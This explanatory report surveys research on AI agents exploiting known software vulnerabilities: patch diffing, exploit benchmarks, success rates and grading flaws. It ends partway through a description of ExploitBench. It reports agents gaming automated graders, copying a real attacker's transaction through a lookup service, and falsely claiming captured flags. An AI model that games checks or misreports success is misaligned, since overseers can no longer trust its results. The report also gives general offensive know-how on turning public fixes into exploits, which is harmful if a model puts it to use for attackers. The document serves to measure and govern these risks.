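# AI agents and known software vulnerabilities: the evidence on exploitation and its use in governance

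## Known vulnerabilities, exploits and AI agents

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's files or running commands on a server without a password. An exploit is the input or code that uses the flaw to do this. Wang, Schiller and colleagues note in *ExploitGym* (2026) that writing exploits remains difficult for human specialists despite decades of research.

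AI agents (language models running in a loop with tools) can now do part of the work of exploiting software vulnerabilities, and attackers have begun to use them for this. These attackers mostly target old flaws. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says in the Hindustan Times article *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. This section therefore begins with how a flaw becomes known and why it can stay unfixed.

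### The life of a vulnerability

Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026) reports that researchers used language-model analysis to help find two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that the official fixes came out on 21 October 2026.

Someone who finds a software flaw normally tells the software's maker privately and withholds the details while the maker writes a fix. The finder often sets a deadline after which the details become public even if there is no fix. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws, has given makers 90 days to write a fix and another 30 to get it to users. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* describes the team's plan to shorten the 90-day period in steps to 30 days by January 2028, because the team thinks AI has made the longer period unsafe.

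At some point the flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the MITRE corporation has maintained since 1999 with US government sponsorship. The two PHP flaws are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. The finder requests an entry from MITRE or another authorised numbering organisation, many of which are software makers. *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that the organisation can reserve a number before the details are complete, reject the request, or mark an entry as disputed if the software's maker denies that the flaw is real. In its own database, NIST then uses only public information to add a severity score and a list of affected versions to the entries it considers most important.

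A CVE entry records that somebody reported a flaw and that a numbering organisation accepted the report. It doesn't show that anyone can exploit the flaw, and the CVE programme doesn't help with fixing it. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the catalogue had over 337,000 entries in March 2026 and was growing by about 248 a day.

Security people sort flaws by where they stand in this process. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed yet. A known vulnerability, or n-day ("one-day" in older papers), is already public and usually has a fix, but it stays open on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. A zero-day can become a known vulnerability. For example, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a system that offices use to manage printers, as zero-days in late August 2026. Once the flaws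 became public, they were known vulnerabilities that anybody could study.

Investigators catch few zero-days in use, although zero-days get most of the attention. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023.

The last stage of a flaw's life, when people install the fix, is the longest and least orderly. A fix protects a machine only once it is installed, and the time between the fix's release and its installation on a given machine is called the patch window. Some machines never get a fix. After cyberattacks on French supermarkets in October 2026, Hindustan Times reported that, according to the refrigeration company Danfoss, most of the controllers that failed were older models that no longer received updates.

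### Why a published fix helps attackers

Anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see what a fix changed. For example, if an update adds a line that rejects file names above a certain length, a reader can infer that the old version accepted longer names and that accepting them could cause harm. Developing an exploit would still take much more work, but the reader now has to search only a few lines instead of the whole program.

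Defenders need the same information to judge how serious a flaw is, whether their own set-up exposes it, and whether the fix closes it. A software maker probably cannot give all of this to its customers without giving any of it to attackers, who can also download the update.

Comparing versions by hand is slow, which used to give the owners of unpatched machines some protection. Google's analysts think language models are well suited to the job because the material on a patched flaw is finite, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). The agent has two versions of the code, the maker's notes, and perhaps some published research to read, whereas a hunt for a zero-day may lead anywhere in the program. This argument is about efficiency, not how often the agent succeeds.

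The comparison can also start before users have an update to install. Many projects write their code in public, so corrected code appears some time before the maker ships a release, an interval researchers call the patch gap. In the PHP case, both a demonstration video and corrected code were public before the official fixes of 21 October. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested the patch gap in the Firefox browser for the research institute Epoch AI. They found that GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, could build working exploits from fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet shipped. The usual two terms don't fit such flaws well, because the maker knows about the flaw and has written the fix, but users can't install it yet.

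### From flaw to harm

Attacking software through a flaw involves several separate steps, which are finding the flaw, triggering it, building an exploit, using the exploit on a live target, and causing harm. Reports of AI hacking often do not distinguish between these steps.

Finding a vulnerability means identifying a mistake in the code that matters for security. With a known vulnerability, someone else has already done this, though an attacker who has only the fix must still work out what it repaired. Skill at finding vulnerabilities doesn't guarantee skill at exploiting them. Chen and colleagues describe a collaboration between the AI developer Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 identified 22 vulnerabilities in the browser, but hundreds of runs costing about $4,000 produced only two successful exploits.

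Triggering a flaw means supplying an input that makes the program go wrong at the faulty spot, often just by crashing. Such an input can serve as a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real, but the term causes confusion because people also use it for complete exploits. Even a crash may be misleading. One of the flaws that Wang and colleagues used came with a five-line input that crashed a special build for developers but produced only a harmless error message in the version meant for ordinary use.

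To build an exploit, someone has to turn that misbehaviour into control, for example by making the program run the attacker's code. Modern systems have general defences, called mitigations, to prevent this. Some shuffle the layout of memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. Others confine the program in a sandbox, so that an attacker who takes it over gains little. Many attempts fail at this step. After the PHP fixes came out, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work, probably written with AI, appeared online, and security teams had to check them one by one.

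In a laboratory, the agent gets an address, a copy of the exact software and a way to restart the target when it breaks. An attacker going after live targets has to find machines that run the vulnerable version, guess how they are configured and avoid detection. Google's analysts report that attackers using language models have also had to cope with invented details and even targets that do not exist.

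A successful exploit only gets an attacker in, and the harm comes from what they do next, such as stealing data or taking over a whole network. This may require no further vulnerability if the attacker finds a usable password. The PaperCut flaws illustrate the last three steps in order. Security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw an attacker, probably also using language models, attack hundreds of organisations. At one of them, the attacker gained control of the network's administrator account within minutes of getting in.

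Benchmarks mostly measure whether agents can trigger vulnerabilities and build exploits. High scores on these early steps can't replace evidence about live targets and harm, which has to come from simulated networks and real incidents.

### Agents and frameworks

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Chen and colleagues tested 17 models in roughly that form, giving each a description of a flaw and having it draft an exploit without running anything. In an agent, the model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text, which it uses to write the next command. This continues until the agent submits an answer, gives up or runs out of time.

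Working in a loop matters a great deal for exploits, because a first attempt rarely works and an agent can learn from each failure. In ExploitGym, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 289 model calls and about 102 minutes per task. Persistence also matters. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks with an average of 54 calls, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15 with an average of 286. Wang and colleagues read Opus 4.7's records and found that it often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable.

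An agent framework is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, records what has happened and manages the task list. Some frameworks divide the work among sub-agents, so that one scans for machines while another tries to break in, and use the results of each step to revise the plan. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* describes attack frameworks of this type, including ARTEX, a free kit released in July 2026.

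An agent's framework and model are separate parts. ARTEX contains no AI and connects to models from American and Chinese companies, while Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, inside Anthropic's coding framework. A result therefore applies to a specific combination of framework and model, and someone can get a more capable attacker by swapping in a stronger model without rewriting the framework.

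### The same skill in attack and defence

Defenders also write exploits. Far more flaws are reported than anyone can fix at once, and a working exploit helps show which are urgent. Software makers can also use one to check that a fix or mitigation works. Huntress, a security company that protects customers, was among those who built PaperCut exploits in a day. ARTEX's developer said he had meant it for authorised security testing. He withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

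An observer who sees only the agent's commands can't easily tell attack from defense, because the two differ in permission and purpose. Developers of AI models therefore have trouble writing a rule that stops attackers without also stopping the people who secure software. Wang and colleagues call exploit-building "inherently dual-use" and leave the question of safeguards to a wider discussion.

Attackers and defenders may not gain equally from agents that write exploits. A defender who has built an exploit still has to produce a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, and the agent does little to speed up that work. An attacker needs only one machine that somebody missed. Defenders can start earlier, though, because software makers can run an agent on their own code before release and have access to systems that outsiders never see. Which side has the greater advantage probably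 depends on how fast fixes reach machines.

### Four questions to ask of a success rate

A success rate depends on what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt, and headlines leave out these choices. ExploitGym, for example, reports them. It gave agents 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel.

The information given to the agent varies between studies. Chen and colleagues define six levels of help, from a bare description of the flaw up to official advisories and related code. In ExploitGym, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the fix. Wang and colleagues call this setup realistic, but for known vulnerabilities it is only partly so, because an attacker often has the fix and lacks the triggering input.

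An exploitation result can depend on both the target's mitigations and the safeguards that a developer puts between its model and the user. The main ExploitGym runs had the mitigations switched off, and vetted-access schemes removed the developers' safety filters. Under those conditions, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17%. When the researchers repeated those 157 with standard mitigations on, it succeeded on 45, or 5% of the full set, although retrying the other tasks might have added a few successes.

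An agent's measured success rate depends partly on how many tries it gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds one time in ten would then succeed at least once in five tries about 41% of the time. Real tries are not independent, because the agent fails on some flaws every time, but more tries still raise the overall chance of success. ExploitGym allowed one try of two hours. In a six-hour test, Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the two-hour point, and all the runs of all the models together solved 239 tasks. An attacker who retries on a private copy of the software uses only computing time, but a failed try on a live server may set off an alarm.

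Studies define success differently. CyberGym, a benchmark from which ExploitGym takes many of its flaws, tests only whether an agent can trigger a flaw, by producing an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the fixed one. Chen and colleagues had a language model grade written exploits against eight criteria, which measures the quality of a draft. ExploitGym hid a secret value, or flag, that an agent could reach only by running code it had no right to run, and then had a second agent check that the first had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 passed the check because the other 90 were captured through a different flaw. The lower figure is the right one for judging how dangerous a particular vulnerability is, while the higher one is closer to the truth for judging whether the machine is safe.

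## Benchmarks built from published web and application flaws

Within about a year, published success rates for agents attacking known flaws fell from 87% to 2.5%. The rates fell because researchers changed the flaws, the software around the model and the scoring, not because the models got worse. Early in 2026, OpenAI ran the test behind the 2.5% figure on a much stronger model and got 90%, a result that also needs some explanation.

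### Fifteen flaws and 87%

For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 known flaws in open-source software and had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 try to exploit them. Most of the flaws were in websites, and a few were in Python packages or in software that isolates programs from each other. The agent had only 91 lines of code. It could browse and search the web, use a command line and run code. The researchers gave it each flaw's CVE description, rebuilt the vulnerable systems on isolated machines and judged by hand whether each attack had worked.

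GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five tries. Individual tries succeeded 40% of the time on average, a figure the paper's abstract leaves out. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none of them. Each GPT-4 run cost $3.52, or about $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with the paper's rough estimate of $25 for a human expert.

The agent depended heavily on the CVE description. Without it, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws (7%). It still identified the right flaw in a third of the cases, but could exploit only one of those. The description therefore seems to have helped the agent build exploits as well as find flaws.

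Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of them, so it probably wasn't relying on exploits in its training data. But the agent could search the web and could have found exploits written by other people.

### CVE-Bench and the fall to 2.5%

Some of the same researchers then helped to build a larger test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025). It uses 40 flaws in free web applications, taken from CVE entries published over six weeks in mid-2024. All were rated critical, with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. The team spent 5 to 24 hours on each flaw, rebuilding the application and writing an exploit to prove that the task was solvable.

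An agent succeeded by reaching any of eight goals: making the site unresponsive, reading its files, creating a file on the server, reading the database, changing the database, logging in as the administrator, raising an ordinary account's privileges, or making the server contact a forbidden address. A program checked the result.

CVE-Bench tests agents in two settings. In the "one-day" setting the agent gets the official description of the flaw, and in the "zero-day" setting it gets only the target and the list of goals. The flaws are all public, so "zero-day" here means only that the agent isn't told about the flaw.

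Zhu and colleagues tested three agent frameworks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave each five tries per flaw. Given a description of each flaw, the Cy-Agent framework exploited one of the 40 (2.5%). *CVE-Bench* is inconsistent about the best result. Its abstract and introduction give 13% with the description, while its results section gives 13% without the description and 25% with it. Zhu and colleagues' conference slides also give 13%, the figure other researchers usually cite.

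Both tests supplied the published description and allowed five tries, so neither the information nor the number of tries explains the fall from 87%. The small size of the 2024 test doesn't explain it either. If the 15 flaws had been a random sample, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 62% and 96%, and even 62% is far above the later results.

The framework explains part of the result, because the same model did about five times better under a different one. Cy-Agent's designers built it for security competitions, where the target is usually clear. On CVE-Bench, it tended to scan the whole machine even though the instructions named the right entry point. The rival framework T-Agent used a supervisor to direct a team of specialised agents, one of which could use a standard tool for attacking databases. When T-Agent was not given the description, 68% of its successes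 were database reads.

The step limit probably mattered too. CVE-Bench stopped each agent after 30 steps. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 averaged more than 30 actions on five of the 15 flaws, and one of its successful attacks took 100. Frameworks count steps differently, but some of the 2024 successes would probably have exceeded the 2025 limit.

The flaws also differed. A third of the 2024 set were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker plant code in a page that other people view, and most of those had only medium severity. Severity scores rise with the ease of an attack as well as with the damage, and Zhu and colleagues treat a critical score as a sign of high exploitability, so a critical rating does not imply that a flaw is harder to exploit. CVE-Bench's wider range of applications, many of which take a lot of exploring, may better explain the fall. Zhu and colleagues did not run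 the 2024 agent on the new flaws, so the two papers can't show how much each cause contributed.

### Errors in the grading

An automatic grader checks for a sign that an attack has worked, and an agent can sometimes produce that sign without carrying out the attack. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe two errors of this kind that they found when auditing their own benchmark.

One grading flaw involved the goal of making a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, and agents had passed by contacting it themselves. The researchers became suspicious because an agent built on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept solving a task that should have needed elaborate preparation. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the application. The change affected three tasks, and success rates fell by up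 to 10%.

The other error affected nine tasks that involved attacking a database by making it pause. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, which appeared there even if the database never ran it. Agents now have to extract specific data, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

The researchers do not explain what these percentages are relative to. The larger one can't be in percentage points on the whole benchmark, because nine of the 40 tasks are only 22.5%. It may mean that the worst-affected agent lost about a third of its successes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the checklist used in the audit, also reports a 33% reduction in CVE-Bench's overestimate of performance. According to the same paper, faults in other agent benchmarks distort results by up to 100% in relative terms, and one of those benchmarks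 counted empty answers as successes.

The audit also found smaller faults. Two tasks treated a failed login as a success, and another let anyone open the administrator's page without a password.

Graders can also be too strict. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, reports that on several targets the grader crashed and the benchmark recorded the crash as a failed attack. Bulanek is the founder of Penetrify, a security vendor, and his evidence is partly that the agent had reported critical findings on those targets, which is weak evidence of success. But a crash is not evidence of whether the attack worked, and counting it as a failure lowers the score.

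### Scores from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a 90% success rate on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI withheld the description of the flaw and the application's source code, and it measured the average success rate of single attempts. These conditions are harder than those under which Cy-Agent and GPT-4o scored 2.5%. Even with a generous allowance for error, models had become far better at attacking ordinary web applications.

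The 90% figure is less reliable. OpenAI used version 1.0 of the benchmark, with the faulty graders, and technical problems limited it to 34 of the 40 tasks. The two main grading errors affected at most 12 tasks. If all 12 were among the 34 and the model was wrongly credited with solving every one, its score would fall to about 55%. The actual reduction is probably smaller, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures. The vulnerabilities had also been public for about 20 months, so the model's training data may well have included discussions of them.

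OpenAI uses the benchmark to see how consistently a model succeeds, not to measure its peak skill. Its security experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward. The company also regards flaws in web applications as less important for overall risk than flaws in operating systems.

Results on a corrected version, 2.1, are much lower, though they come from different models. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models with publicly accessible weights or interfaces. The table shows their results for the strongest of the four, Kimi-K2.5, alongside the earlier figures.

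| Test | Model and agent | Version | Description given | Tries per flaw | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Cy-Agent | Original | Yes | 5 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | No | 1 | 90% (34 tasks) |
| Fan and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5, fixed agent | 2.1 | No | 1 | 18.3% |
| Fan and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5, fixed agent | 2.1 | No | 16 | 20.0% |
| Fan and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5, self-revising agent | 2.1 | No | Up to 16 | 37.5% |
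| Fan and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5, fixed agent | 2.1 | Yes | 16 | 37.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5, self-revising agent | 2.1 | Yes | Up to 16 | 45.0% |

Extra tries barely helped the fixed agent when it had no description. Its success rate was 18.3% with one try and 20% with 16, because it solved more or less the same eight flaws every time. If the tries had been independent, the rate with 16 would have been 96%. GPT-4's results in 2024 varied much more from try to try, and its success rate rose from 40% with one try to 87% with five. A success rate for one try is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve, unless the researchers also report how the rate grows with more tries.

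Revising the agent helped more than rerunning it unchanged. After a failed run, CyberEvolver has a model summarise the record, diagnose what went wrong and rewrite parts of the agent, such as its instructions, its stock of techniques and how it filters output. It creates several variants, keeps the most promising and tries again. With the same budget of 16 runs, this nearly doubled Kimi-K2.5's score when the agent was not given the description. An attacker with a private copy of the target could do the same, so tests with a fixed agent probably underestimate what a model can do.

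### Leaked answers

An agent can also satisfy the grader without cheating and still not show the skill that the researchers wanted to measure. The clearest example is a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, which tested whether an ordinary coding agent could recreate 20 past attacks on financial programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. a16z crypto invests in cryptocurrency businesses, so it has a stake in how safe such programs appear.

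All 20 cases involved price manipulation. A lending program may calculate an asset's value from balances that anyone can change by trading. An attacker who briefly distorts those balances can borrow far more than the asset is worth. A manipulable price is fairly easy to spot, but profiting from it requires a chain of transactions that fit together.

The team gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the address of the vulnerable program, tools for testing code, and a copy of the blockchain from before the attack. They told it to find the price-manipulation flaw and write an exploit, and counted any profit above $100 as a success. The agent succeeded in 10 of 20 cases.

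The agent's records showed that it had looked up what happened after its starting point, found the real attacker's transaction and used it as a template. It could do this because the team had connected it to a public service for looking up source code, which also lists transactions. Once the team cut off access to later events, the agent succeeded in 2 of 20 cases.

The 50% result measures how well the agent can copy an attack. That ability matters because anyone who wants to exploit a known vulnerability can also study earlier attacks, and an agent that turns a record of one attack into working code could be useful against other programs with the same flaw. Only the 10% result measures how well the agent can devise an attack itself.

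The team next wrote guidance for the agent, covering common patterns of price manipulation, a procedure for auditing a program, and templates for several kinds of attack. The success rate rose to 14 of 20, or 70%. But the guidance was drawn from the same 20 attacks, so it covered every type of flaw in the test. a16z crypto presents the figure as an upper limit on what written knowledge could add. The figure is not an estimate of how the agent would do on unfamiliar attacks.

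Even with this guidance the agent failed six times, although it correctly identified the flaw each time. It often gave up because it had misjudged the profit, so not every failure reflected an inability to write the exploit. In one case it assessed each lending market separately and concluded that an attack would be unprofitable, while the real attacker had combined several markets. In another it found the right strategy but dropped it after underestimating the return. When the team set the threshold for success at $10,000, the agent abandoned attacks that had earned more than $1 million in reality. It was more persistent when the team lowered the threshold to $100.

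### Reproducing a flaw

The largest studies test an easier task than attacking a target that somebody else has set up. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built CVE-GENIE, a team of agents that tries to reproduce a flaw from its CVE entry. The agents collect the source code, the fix and any security advisories, build the vulnerable version of the software, and write an exploit and a program to check that it works. They reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 each. For comparison, Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws.

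This is a weaker result than exploitation for three reasons. CVE-GENIE builds its own target, so it can choose a configuration in which the flaw is exposed. If an advisory contains a proof of concept, the agents use it. Reproducing a flaw may also take fewer steps than a real attack. In the paper's main example, a code library that reads database queries fails on certain input, and CVE-GENIE only had to install the library and trigger the failure. To harm anyone, an attacker would first have to find an application that passes outsiders' text to the library.

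*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) shows that much of the difficulty lies in building a working application around the flaw. Shaikh, who works at the software company Dynatrace, had agents write a small application around each vulnerable package, with features that made it easy to exploit. He graded the outcomes on a scale from "triggered" to "compromised" instead of recording only success or failure. The agents built a working application for 424 of 603 flaws from the CVE-GENIE collection and at least triggered 96.5% of those, or 67.8% of the full set. CVE-GENIE's own results support this, since Shaikh attributes 360 of its 413 failures to problems with the set-up, technical errors, or runs that hit a limit on time or cost.

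Automated reproduction of known flaws seems to be improving. *CVE-Factory* (2026) presents another system for turning CVE entries into runnable tasks and reports a verified success rate of 66.2% on recent flaws. The main use of such systems is to give defenders and researchers realistic material at low cost, but an attacker could also use them to build a private copy of a target for practice.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws, but it supplies the target program. Its 1,507 flaws, from 188 projects, were found by a Google service that feeds random input to open-source programs. Almost all the code is in C or C++, and the flaws involve memory handling, so the benchmark overlaps little with tests on web applications. In the main task, the agent gets the unpatched code and a description of the flaw. An easier version also provides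 the fix, which is closer to the position of someone attacking a known vulnerability.

The best models of 2025 reproduced about a fifth of the flaws in the main task. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 22% when allowed to reason at length before acting, up from 7.7%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The agents also produced inputs that still crashed programs after the official fixes, helping to expose 18 that were incomplete.

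Causing a crash in CyberGym falls far short of taking control of a machine. In ExploitGym, agents had the crashing input from the start, and their success rates were still low.

### Where agents break down

Several of these studies found agents that recognised a flaw but could not exploit it. GPT-4 showed this pattern in 2024 when it had no CVE description, as did GPT-5.4 in the a16z tests. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, looked for the same pattern in 13 open-source frameworks for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They ran all 13 on the same web challenges with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. More than 15 researchers then spent four months reading over 1,500 records of the runs.

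In the challenge that depended on a published CVE, about 57% of runs matched the target to the right CVE but then failed to build a working attack. Agents did worse in the challenge that required combining several flaws, where 83% of runs stalled because the agent either missed one of the flaws or couldn't put them together.

Agents also claimed successes they had not achieved. Eight of the 13 frameworks submitted a false flag at least once, often because the agent had mistaken other text for the hidden value. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not fix this. A grader can reject a false flag, but an agent working against a real system may wrongly conclude that it has finished and stop early.

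Elaborate frameworks did little to prevent these failures. Two general coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, received only short instructions and still scored higher than most of the specialised frameworks. Peng and colleagues also removed the libraries of security knowledge from six frameworks, and three of them improved noticeably, because the libraries had led the agents to try attacks that didn't fit the target. Such libraries helped reliably only when they contained tested exploits for the specific flaw. This fits the a16z result, where guidance drawn from the very same attacks raised the success rate sevenfold. For known vulnerabilities, a published exploit may help an agent more than general advice or a more complicated framework.

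A failed run doesn't always show which skill was missing. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built artificial security tasks in which an agent had to find a piece of information, complete other steps and then use the information. They added checkpoints and saw that in many failed runs Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had seemed bad at remembering the information, had never found it. When the agent got a hint about which services it was dealing with, it found the information in 95.4% of runs, compared with 65.5% when it got an irrelevant message of the same length.

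The researchers then gave the same hint to a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which made its results worse. More of the newer model's failures came later in the task, after it had found the information. So an explanation of why one generation of models fails may not hold for the next. Peng and colleagues used models from early 2026 or before, and the gap they found between naming a flaw and exploiting it may already have narrowed. OpenAI's 90% result suggests that it has for simple web flaws, though that figure comes from the version of CVE-Bench with the faulty graders.

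## Benchmarks on browsers, operating systems and other hardened software

Most attacks on browsers and operating systems corrupt the program's memory, and software makers have spent decades adding mitigations to prevent this. In May 2026, researchers published two benchmarks that test agents on such software.

ExploitGym counts how many flaws an agent can turn into working attacks, and ExploitBench measures how far the agent gets with each flaw. The best model overall was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has not released to the general public. With mitigations on, it still exploited 5% of the flaws in ExploitGym and 44% of those in ExploitBench. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scores much higher, although its perfect score on ExploitBench overstates its skill.

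### How ExploitGym works

Wang and colleagues gathered 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 are in V8 (the JavaScript engine of Chrome and related browsers), and 193 are in the Linux kernel. Some of the kernel flaws came from a Google programme that rewards exploits, so someone had already exploited them. For many of the others, the researchers had an input that triggered the flaw but no proof that it could lead to an attack.

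The agent gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the fix. The vulnerable program runs on a separate machine, which the agent can attack and reset any number of times. That machine holds the flag, whose value changes from run to run. In the kernel tasks, the agent starts inside a confined area and has to break into the kernel itself, because even administrator rights within that area do not give access to the flag.

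Human experts reviewed 58 runs to check the judges, the agents that decide whether an exploit used the intended flaw. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. A judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and in the other two it accepted an exploit that had used the wrong flaw.

Both judges scored most runs, and people settled their disagreements. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If it wrongly accepted exploits in those runs as often as in the check, Mythos Preview's total would be about five too high, which would hardly change the result.

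The main runs allowed one two-hour attempt per flaw, with mitigations off. The developers also lifted their filters for these runs (with OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress). The models still refused some tasks because of their training: GPT-5.4 refused 36 and GLM-5.1 refused 23. These refusals count as failures, although they don't measure skill.

### Flags, intended flaws and mitigations

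The table gives the two leading models' results, from flags captured to attacks that still worked with mitigations on. Percentages are of all 898 tasks.

| Model and result | All tasks (898) | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, captured the flag | 226 (25.2%) | – | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, used the intended flaw | 157 (17.5%) | 107 | 38 | 12 |
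| Mythos Preview, succeeded again with mitigations on | 45 (5.0%) | 25 | 17 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, captured the flag | 210 (23.4%) | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5, used the intended flaw | 120 (13.4%) | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, succeeded again with mitigations on | 21 (2.3%) | 10 | 3 | 8 |

Mythos Preview captured 69 of its flags through a flaw other than the one it was given. Usually the agent had found a more powerful flaw near the given one. Less often, it concluded that the given flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for another. A published flaw may therefore lead an agent to neighbouring flaws that the fix does not cover. However, the benchmark uses old versions of the software, and developers have probably fixed many of these neighbouring flaws since.

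The two leading models each solved about the same share of V8 tasks as of ordinary program tasks, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder to exploit. Mythos Preview solved 20.6% of the program tasks and 20.5% of the V8 tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 13.7% and 14.6%. The kernel was harder for both models. Every program on a machine shares the kernel's memory, which makes its layout difficult to predict, and many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker cannot fully control. GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many kernel tasks as Mythos Preview, and no other model solved more than one.

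GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task. Counting the failures, that comes to about $260 for each success.

The mitigations in the reruns included random memory layouts for all three kinds of software and a sandbox inside V8 that confines an attacker to the memory holding a web page's objects. Among the models not in the table, GPT-5.4 repeated 3 of its 54 successes with these mitigations on, and the other four repeated none of their combined 38.

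The 45 successes are a minimum for what Mythos Preview could do against these targets, because the researchers did not retry the 741 tasks it had failed the first time and reran each of the others only once. Agents don't always repeat a success even when nothing has changed, so some of the 112 failed reruns may have been due to chance. The mitigations therefore probably stopped fewer than 112 of the 157 attacks that had first succeeded.

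In the benchmark's V8 tasks, the agent attacks the engine as a separate program, which has less protection than a real browser even with the mitigations on. In Chrome, an attacker who takes over the engine is still inside a second sandbox, which separates the page from the rest of the computer. Mythos Preview's 17 surviving V8 successes therefore did not amount to browser takeovers.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote ExploitGym, which compares their companies' models. The university researchers designed the benchmark and the methods, while the companies commented on the design, gave access to models and helped with some of the runs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, published by Anthropic, that the company itself ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. They also say that all models had identical prompts, but Wang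 and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. The extra instructions could have affected Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, but they are unlikely to explain why it solved ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

### Time limits and impossible tasks

With a two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. The researchers therefore ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit.

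Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then stopped improving, while Mythos Preview kept improving well past two hours. A short time limit therefore understates the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

The published overlaps between models imply that the two-hour runs solved 190 different tasks. The six-hour runs raised the total to 239, or 27% of the benchmark. Mythos Preview must have solved nearly all of the 49 additional tasks, since Opus 4.6 had stopped improving early. The longer runs were also new attempts, so the extra hours may not account for the whole gain.

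Models also differ in which tasks they solve. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks. Someone who used both for two hours per task would have solved 186, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview alone.

Some of the tasks may be impossible, because many of the flaws came from automated testing, which looks for crashes, and not every crash can be exploited. Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every task, so they could not say how many can be solved. Mythos Preview's success rate on exploitable flaws in two hours therefore lies between 17.5%, if all 898 tasks are exploitable, and 66%, if only the 239 solved tasks are. A low score on ExploitGym is weak evidence that an agent would fail on a flaw already known to be exploitable.

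### ExploitBench's sixteen steps

An agent that fails an ExploitGym task may have nearly succeeded or made no progress. To distinguish these cases, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 steps and grades each one separately. It tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, with the engine's sandbox and other standard mitigations on.

The 16 steps fall into five tiers:

1. Reach the faulty code (2 steps).
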